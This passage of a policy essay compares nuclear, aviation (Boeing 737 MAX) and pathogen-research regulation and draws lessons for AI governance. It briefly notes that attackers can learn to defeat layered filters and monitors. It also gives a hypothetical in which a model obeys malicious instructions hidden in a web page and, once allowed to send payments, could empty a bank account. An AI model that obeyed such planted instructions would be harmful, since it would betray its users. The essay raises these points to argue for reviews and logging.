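The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to run the NRC. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more authority. The agency tightened operator training, required changes to control rooms and set up an office to study incidents. It had begun stationing resident inspectors at some plants in 1978, and after the accident it extended the program to every site. These inspectors work at the plant full time, so they can watch repairs and talk to the staff as well as read the files. Some AI companies have recently tried a similar idea by admitting embedded assessors.

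The power companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to watch how people run a plant. It gives the plant a confidential rating that can affect insurance costs, and the company's chief executive has to hear the rating in front of other chief executives. INPO can't revoke a license, but every company had reason to care about the worst operator, because another meltdown could have turned the public against all of them.

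No US commercial reactor has melted down since. It is hard to say how much the reforms contributed, because operators also gained decades of experience.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001, after cracked tubes were found in the lid of a reactor vessel at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March. NRC staff concluded that the plant failed four of the agency's five safety principles, according to documents on the website of NIRS, an antinuclear group. The staff prepared an order to shut the plant down, then shelved it and agreed to a February 16 shutdown.

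On March 7, 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. It had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

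*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant. The staff used guidance meant for license amendments instead, and the agency did not explain its decision for more than a year. The NRC's risk estimate was above the level it generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low. The NRC had not calculated the uncertainty, which the consultants believed was large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

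The agency's Inspector General attributed the delay "in large part" to a desire to limit FirstEnergy's costs (quoted in the agency's reply, NRC 2003). The NRC chairman called the Inspector General's report largely "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". An official in the Inspector General's office stood by the report but told ENR, an engineering magazine, that it did not accuse the staff of sacrificing public safety.

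The dispute concerned six or seven weeks, but the corrosion had been going on for years. During a refueling shutdown in 2000, the resident inspector had been shown rust and boric acid on the lid. Inspectors also knew that acid deposits were clogging the plant's air monitors. They didn't realize what these signs meant and didn't fully report them. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. In a 2006 settlement with the Justice Department, the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

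Afterwards the NRC required more thorough inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid damage. GAO thought these changes made the same problem unlikely to recur, but it recommended better ways to notice a plant in decline and proper guidance on shutdowns. The NRC disagreed with both.

### Did licensing strangle the industry?

In his executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump blames the commission for the decline in new reactors. According to the order, 133 of the reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. He argues that the commission worries about remote risks, ignores the harm from other energy sources and charges applicants by the hour.

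Reviews are expensive. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor getting one design certified. The paper puts a typical advanced reactor review at $89 million and 42 months, counting both the applicant's and the regulator's work. New demands during construction can cost far more than the review. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8% for a half-built plant, each year of delay adds $400 million in interest.

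Applicants also cause some of the delay. NuScale redesigned its emergency cooling valves during the review, so the NRC had to check them again. In November 2026 the NRC extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant because the applicant wanted more time to answer questions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026).

Licensing also can't explain why companies didn't build reactors that already had licenses. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities were canceling orders before Three Mile Island. Cheap natural gas later undercut new plants, and several companies that won licenses in the 2010s never started construction. The two reactors that did open, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012, started about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. In South Carolina,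 the owners abandoned two licensed reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Regulation contributed to the trouble, because a rule on aircraft impacts had forced design changes, but so did unfinished engineering, badly made components and the main contractor's bankruptcy, which a faster license would not have fixed.

Trump's order requires a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months, with limited exceptions. To enforce the deadline, it caps the fees the NRC can recover. It also requires the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, after a 2024 law required it not to limit those benefits unnecessarily. This partly reverses the 1974 split, since the regulator again has a duty to help the industry grow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says that Trump's nuclear orders "compromised the political independence" of the NRC, as Murphy reported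 in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this and said the staff would take longer than 18 months when safety required it.

The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its rules. In March 2026, officials said they would meet the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reported that by May the agency was working on 33 rules at once, compared with its usual three to six a year. A September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) put the final environmental and radiation rules in February 2027, and Nieh expected the overhaul to continue well into that year. Meanwhile, the NRC said it was getting closer to reviewing applications within 18 months.

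In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent expert committee to novel and safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). That may be sensible for a familiar design, but drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later, and a reactor flaw could take much longer to show up.

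### Drawing a fault tree for an AI model

Engineers can draw a fault tree for a reactor because people designed its parts, gave each one a function and have watched many of them fail. The parts also follow physical laws that don't change after licensing. Touzet and colleagues explain that current AI models are different because training adjusts all of a model's weights together, and developers have no blueprint showing which weights would have to go wrong for the model to deceive a user or help a criminal. Developers also have little accident data.

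Even if a high score on a biology test reliably predicted that a model could help someone build a weapon, the score would be only one input to a risk estimate, as Touzet and colleagues point out. A regulator would also need to know how many people would seek that help, whether they could do the laboratory work, and whether anyone would stop them. Touzet and colleagues suggest asking experts for probabilities and revising them as evidence arrives. Nuclear analysts also use expert judgment, but mostly where they lack measured failure rates. An AI risk assessment would consist almost entirely of such judgments, so the consultants' complaint about the Davis-Besse estimate would apply even more strongly.

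Developers do put more conventional safeguards around a model, such as filters on its answers and software that monitors for suspicious accounts, and a regulator could ask for a fault tree of these. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and the account monitor misses one in 100 of those that get past the filter, together they miss one in 10,000. But unlike a reactor's pumps, which fail by accident, these safeguards face people trying to defeat them. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a competent attacker learns from each failure and looks for a trick that defeats both safeguards.

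In all five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power, regulators combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. A containment building provides some protection even if analysts have misjudged the odds of a meltdown. Developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees about a model's behavior, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems.

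*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, arms races or treaties, and a smaller, newer group looks at domestic safety rules. Hatz largely defends the comparison, arguing that it gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and catastrophe, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can help them see what won't work. Critics object that AI is general-purpose software, mostly in private hands, and much harder to detect than nuclear material.

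These objections matter most when someone wants to copy an institution outright. Many researchers have discussed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but most also stress that software is far harder to monitor. A similar problem affects a proposal Hatz found in the work on domestic regulation, which would require developers to show that their risks fall below a set threshold. The proposal resembles modern reactor regulation, but reactor regulators can ask for a calculation that uses measured failure rates. Without such rates, an AI developer could meet the threshold by choosing optimistic experts to estimate its risks.

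Other parts of reactor regulation, such as incident reporting, don't depend on a reliable probability. One of the papers Hatz reviewed recommends that AI developers decide in advance which incidents they will report. A warning like the one from Davis-Besse in 1977 would then be more likely to reach other companies before the same mistake did serious damage.

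## Aircraft certification: when the company checks itself

Engineers can analyze an airliner part by part, as they can a reactor, but the airliner's regulator leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of Boeing's own employees to decide on its behalf whether a new Boeing aircraft meets the rules. Flying became very safe under this kind of system. But in October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

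### How a design gets its certificate

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. An airline needs both before it can legally carry passengers.

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which set out the analyses and tests it will use to show that each system complies. Someone has to review the results and make a formal finding of compliance. If a feature is new or the rules don't quite fit it, the FAA can open an issue paper, a written negotiation that the two sides must finish before the FAA approves the aircraft.

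Much of the work concerns failures. Engineers ask what would happen if a system stopped working or did the wrong thing, and they classify each failure by how severe its effects would be. More severe failures have to be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work, or a significantly smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
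| Hazardous | Pilots may not cope reliably; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of the rarest failures from the failure rates of parts, as they do for reactors. The rules also forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

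The class therefore affects the design. If an unwanted movement of the tail counts as major, the system may be able to rely on one sensor, but if it counts as catastrophic, the system needs a backup. The class can also depend on a guess about how quickly pilots will react, because a failure that a pilot corrects in four seconds is much less serious than the same failure left uncorrected for ten.

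### The case for delegation

US law lets the FAA delegate tests, inspections and findings to qualified private people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes in detail how this worked for the MAX. The FAA set up the review team after the crashes, and its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing program. To do all the work itself, the FAA would have needed something like a second Boeing engineering department, and would have struggled to hire people who knew the aircraft as well as Boeing's staff did.

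Most aviation authorities delegate, and the safety record is excellent. In the five years before the review, airlines worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the early 1970s the rate was closer to one in every few hundred thousand. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation is reckless, though it doesn't prove that delegation makes flying safer, since engines, navigation and pilot training also improved.

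The FAA also changed the form of delegation over those decades. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers and deal with them directly. Under rules it adopted in 2005, it authorizes the company, which selects and manages its own representatives. Boeing representatives had to try to settle questions inside the company first, and had to file a summary of any conversation with FAA engineers.

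In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

### MCAS grows

The 737 received its type certificate in 1967, and the MAX was the 13th model. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the Changed Product Rule generally requires the changed parts and any parts the change affects to meet current standards. The rest can stay as it was. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money.

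Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. In some maneuvers, they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

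At first MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Because the stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second, a mistaken activation could last about nine seconds under the new limit, up from about two. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

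Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognize the problem in one second and react within another three, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. Those reaction times came from FAA guidance for test flights, where the pilot knows which failure is coming. Airline pilots don't expect a failure, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support the numbers. Even one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in internal documents but did not tell the FAA, and no FAA rule required it to.

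Boeing never updated its safety assessment to reflect the redesign. The assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, the high-speed version. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing's engineers saw no need for an update because they considered high speed the critical case.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from the FAA. The company told the House committee that it had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to regulators, described it as new, and disclosed its expansion to low speeds. FAA staff also observed the expanded version during flight tests.

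In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. A Boeing representative who acted for the FAA agreed.

The certification of the MAX produced 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS. Boeing scattered its description of the system across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous model, and different FAA groups received different pieces. On March 30, 2016, about three hours after Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the pilot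 knew about it.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the review to Boeing. It had initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. It had kept the right to approve the main safety document on the stabilizer, then delegated that to Boeing in December. In January 2017 it rejected a second safety document, on the flight control computer, because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX in March.

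The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. This judgment is easier to make after two crashes, but the specialists would only have needed to use an existing procedure for unusual features, and Boeing was using the stabilizer in a way that the regulations had never addressed.

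### How one sensor passed

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of its nose, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who also represented the FAA asked colleagues whether a single bad sensor could cause trouble with MCAS. The design didn't change. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against attempts to rebalance the aircraft, another engineer asked about faulty readings. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A review meeting then decided that no redesign was necessary, partly because other systems would also react to the failure.

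The formal analysis also missed the problem. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, counting on the pilot to correct it, so the ban on single faults didn't apply. In rarer flight conditions, it rated the failure as hazardous, which set a target of 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance of being in those conditions, so the equipment could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard approach. The discount makes sense only if the failure is much less dangerous in ordinary flight, and both MAX crashes followed ordinary takeoffs.

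Boeing also analyzed combinations of failures, but for these sensors it considered only the worst case, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing didn't redo the analysis when it added MCAS. It never properly examined the simpler case, in which one sensor gave false readings and the other worked.

The Changed Product Rule had a similar gap. Boeing hadn't changed the sensors and MCAS didn't affect them, so they counted as neither changed nor affected parts, even though they affected MCAS. The review team recommended extending the rule to parts that affect a change.

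### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew flew to Jakarta in a MAX with a newly installed, faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it, until a third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut electric power to the stabilizer. The captain reported several warnings to maintenance but didn't mention using the cutoff switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

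Nine days later the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on handling a runaway stabilizer. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines on November 10. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

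### Pilots, Boeing or the FAA?

Investigators agree that false sensor readings triggered MCAS in both crashes, but they disagree about how much other factors were to blame. Indonesia's final report identified nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. These included the plane's design and mistakes by the pilots, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The Indonesian investigators also rejected a mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair because the photographs showed a different aircraft.

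Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart objected that it covered the crew's performance too briefly. The NTSB also thought that a bird had probably hit the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. Ethiopia and the United States both had interests at stake, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is American. The pilots' actions may well have contributed to the crash, but Boeing's analysis relied on pilots responding correctly within seconds, so their failure to do so is also evidence against the analysis.

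The two American-led reviews disagree about delegation. The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and blamed "regulatory capture". The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation can be safe if the FAA stays sufficiently involved. The House staff found some evidence of capture, such as FAA managers overruling their own specialists on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

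MCAS is a weaker example of a regulator willing to overlook problems. Boeing employees planned how to describe it so that it would attract less scrutiny, which would have been unnecessary with such a regulator. The FAA's specialists didn't understand MCAS well enough to object, so nobody had to overrule them.

Rule-breaking doesn't explain the approval either. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances".

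Delegation failed because the FAA had to choose which systems to examine directly and relied on Boeing to tell it what was new. By 2016 the agency no longer knew which questions to ask about MCAS. When Boeing made the system more powerful, nothing in the process required the company to redo its analysis or returned the work to the FAA.

### Repairs to the aircraft and the law

Boeing says the redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and leaves pilots enough control to override it. These changes correspond to three of the safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft: the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's authority over the stabilizer. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately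 influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and must report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must check at several points during certification whether a system has changed so much that it counts as novel. For critical systems, it must also examine the assumptions about human behavior before it delegates the findings. These provisions address what went wrong with MCAS quite directly, but they depend on the FAA having staff who can recognize a bad assumption. In its 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably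 identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

The act also created an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety. Boeing had changed whom its FAA representatives reported to, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but didn't eliminate them. A few weeks earlier, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, had blown off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts. That was a production failure that a better design review would not have prevented.

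Boeing still has delegated authority, which the FAA renewed in 2025 until 2028. The FAA took over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

### What certification can't find out

Certification tests a design against assumptions about how parts fail and how people behave. Accident investigators can find out whether the assumptions were true, because they have flight recorders, maintenance records and the wreckage.

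By international agreement, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and other countries can take part. Indonesia investigated the Lion Air crash, and Australia sent a representative, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* from the ATSB, Australia's accident investigator. In the United States, the NTSB is independent of the FAA and doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no approval of its own to defend. National loyalties can still influence an investigation, but other investigators can challenge its published findings, as they did over Flight 302.

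Aviation also collects reports of failures that didn't cause a crash, and some of this reporting is mandatory. The House committee cites a count of at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Those reports could have been a starting point for estimating how often MCAS might receive a false reading. The Lion Air crew that survived on October 28 had even more useful information. The next morning's pilots could have learned from a full report which switches to use, though it would not have fixed the aircraft.

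AI developers also do much of their own testing. Some bills would rely on private auditors, but these auditors would have the same difficulty knowing what to ask. An AI model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Suppose a model sometimes obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. If it can only write summaries, the result may be a bad summary. If the developer then lets it send payments without a person's approval, the same weakness could empty a bank account. A rule that required a new review only after retraining would miss this, just as the Changed Product Rule missed the sensors. A regulator could also require a new review when a developer gives a model more power to act on its own. To investigate an incident, the regulator would need a rule that developers keep logs of what the model did.

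## Pathogen research: permits for experiments with unknown results

The rules for research that alters viruses are the nearest precedent for requiring permission to train an AI model. A biologist who alters a virus may not know what it will do until the experiment is over, and AI developers also learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Drugs, reactors and airliners are less close precedents because they are products that a regulator can examine before the public depends on them.

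### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain recombinant experiments until someone had assessed the hazards, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

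In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this principle into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory with good safety practices (P1) to a sealed one with airlocks (P4). Researchers could also use weakened bacteria that would barely survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as splicing in the genes for very potent toxins. Local committees checked each laboratory's precautions, and a national committee advised NIH on difficult cases and on changes to the rules.

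The levels were educated guesses, because nobody had seen recombinant DNA hurt anyone. To test one of the fears, NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in mice into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most recombinant experiments no longer needed federal approval. Starting strict and loosening the rules as evidence came in worked well here, partly because thousands of laboratories were soon doing such experiments and any common danger would have shown up quickly. Regulators can't collect evidence about pandemics by letting many laboratories run experiments and watching for harm.

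The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026), not a license. A university that accepts the funding must follow them even in recombinant projects that someone else pays for, but a company without NIH support can legally ignore them. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have covered industry but passed none. Many companies complied voluntarily, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city.

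### Select agents: a license to keep a germ

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The next year Congress tightened control over "select agents", the listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. A laboratory must register before it may possess anything on the list, and the regulators can refuse or revoke the registration. The registration is therefore a license, and it applies no matter who funds the work.

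An applicant names the agents, the rooms and the people involved, and writes safety and security plans. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law bars some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions. Inspectors review the plans and visit the laboratory. Certain experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to a useful drug, need separate approval.

In June 2014 a registered CDC laboratory was preparing anthrax bacteria for a test of new equipment. A scientist treated the bacteria with acid to kill them and checked for growth a day later. Nothing had grown, so the staff sent samples to less secure CDC laboratories. About a week later, someone noticed growth on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. Dozens of workers may have come into contact with live anthrax, though none fell ill.

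CDC had registration, vetted staff and secure rooms, but it had not properly tested its method of killing the bacteria. Staff believed the samples were dead and therefore no longer subject to the select agent rules. Since 2017 the rules have required laboratories to validate such methods. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) also mentions that in July 2014 researchers found live smallpox virus in the cold room of an FDA laboratory, in vials that nobody could have registered or inspected because everyone had forgotten them.

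### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. By 2011 two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had tested whether the virus could change to spread easily between people. Both worked with ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. Fouchier's team introduced three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could travel through the air between cages. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, with a similar result.

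Experiments like these are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most gain-of-function work is harmless. The controversial experiments make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural mutations to watch for.

According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers voluntarily stopped such H5N1 work for about a year, until January 2013. In October 2014, after the accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, seven of which later received exemptions, while GAO counts 21. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, concluded in 2016 that only a small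 subset of gain-of-function work was risky enough to need extra review.

### Four referrals

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH and CDC, adopted a new review, usually known as P3CO. An agency that wanted to fund a proposal first had to decide whether the experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a germ that had been made more transmissible or virulent and was likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious disease. The agency referred any such proposal to a group of HHS experts, who asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The experts then made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

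By September 2022 the group had received three proposals, all from the same NIH institute. By July 2025 the total was four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The process affected the projects that reached it. Researchers modified three of them or dropped parts, and the fourth didn't receive funding.

It is much harder to say how many projects should have reached the HHS review group. NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on a separate watch list. Most were probably not meant to make anything more dangerous, so that figure isn't a count of missed referrals. But the group could review only what the agencies sent, and nobody outside the agencies checked the rest.

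GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert said some readers might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear, yet the institute that made all the referrals had written its own guidance, telling staff to refer doubtful cases. HHS also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret, so GAO couldn't judge whether they had the right expertise. Officials replied that staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but HHS could have described the group's expertise without them. As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's recommendations on either point.

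The NSABB objected instead that P3CO covered only pathogens that were both very contagious and very harmful. Covid had shown how much damage a contagious virus with a low fatality rate could do, so in 2022 the board proposed reviewing work on such pathogens too (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

### What applies in December 2026

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, to take effect on May 6, 2025. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the ferret experiments, gave it an A minus but thought it still left the public with too little information, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied until then. In June NIH suspended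 the projects it thought the order might cover.

The replacement came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers experiments that could cause serious harm to society and that aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. If a project might meet this definition, a single new review body of officials and outside experts advises the funding agency on whether it does.

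Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. As of late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, had listed none from NIH, and the suspended work remained on hold. The select agent rules and the NIH guidelines still apply. But none of these rules requires permission for a privately funded experiment on an unlisted pathogen at a company that takes no federal research money. The new policy leaves that problem to future legislation.

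| Rules | What triggers them | Who first decides whether they apply | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Use of recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA | Researcher and local committee | Covered at institutions with NIH support for such research |
| Select agent program | Possession of a listed agent | Congress and regulators, through the list | Covered |
| P3CO (2017) | "Reasonably anticipated" enhanced pathogen | Funding agency | Not covered |
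| July 2026 policy | Seven outcomes, plus possible serious harm | Researcher, in a signed statement | Institutions with federal life sciences funding must report it |

### Lists and definitions

A list of pathogens is easy to apply, because a laboratory knows whether it holds Ebola virus and an inspector can check the freezer. Keeping the list up to date is harder. Officials told GAO that listing the virus that causes Covid would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork during the pandemic. The law let officials waive those duties for at most 60 days. In November 2021 they listed only certain hybrids between that virus and the original SARS virus.

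A definition based on what a pathogen could do avoids this delay because it covers a new virus from the day it is discovered. But applying it requires predicting the results of experiments, which researchers run because they can't predict the results. In 2001 Australian scientists reported an attempt to make mice infertile for pest control. They had added a gene for an immune-system protein to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. A reviewer could easily have approved the original plan.

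The July 2026 policy partly accounts for unexpected results. A researcher whose work turns out to meet the definition must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The office of Morgan Griffith, a Republican congressman, has published a bill that would combine the two approaches by listing types of dangerous research and letting an independent board add new ones by majority vote.

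The NIH guidelines instead apply according to the technique a researcher uses, so they can cover a harmless engineered bacterium and leave out a deadly natural virus. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards and cutting the paperwork for low-risk work. A compute threshold for AI has the same weakness, since the amount of computation is fairly easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A rule for any model that "could help someone build a weapon" would be closer to the hazard, but the developer would have to guess before training whether it applied.

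### When the applicant decides whether to apply

Even an excellent review has no effect on a project that never reaches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 proposals are dangerous, researchers flag 100 of them, and reviewers stop 80 of those. In the approval formula given earlier, *c* is then 40%, although reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous proposals they see.

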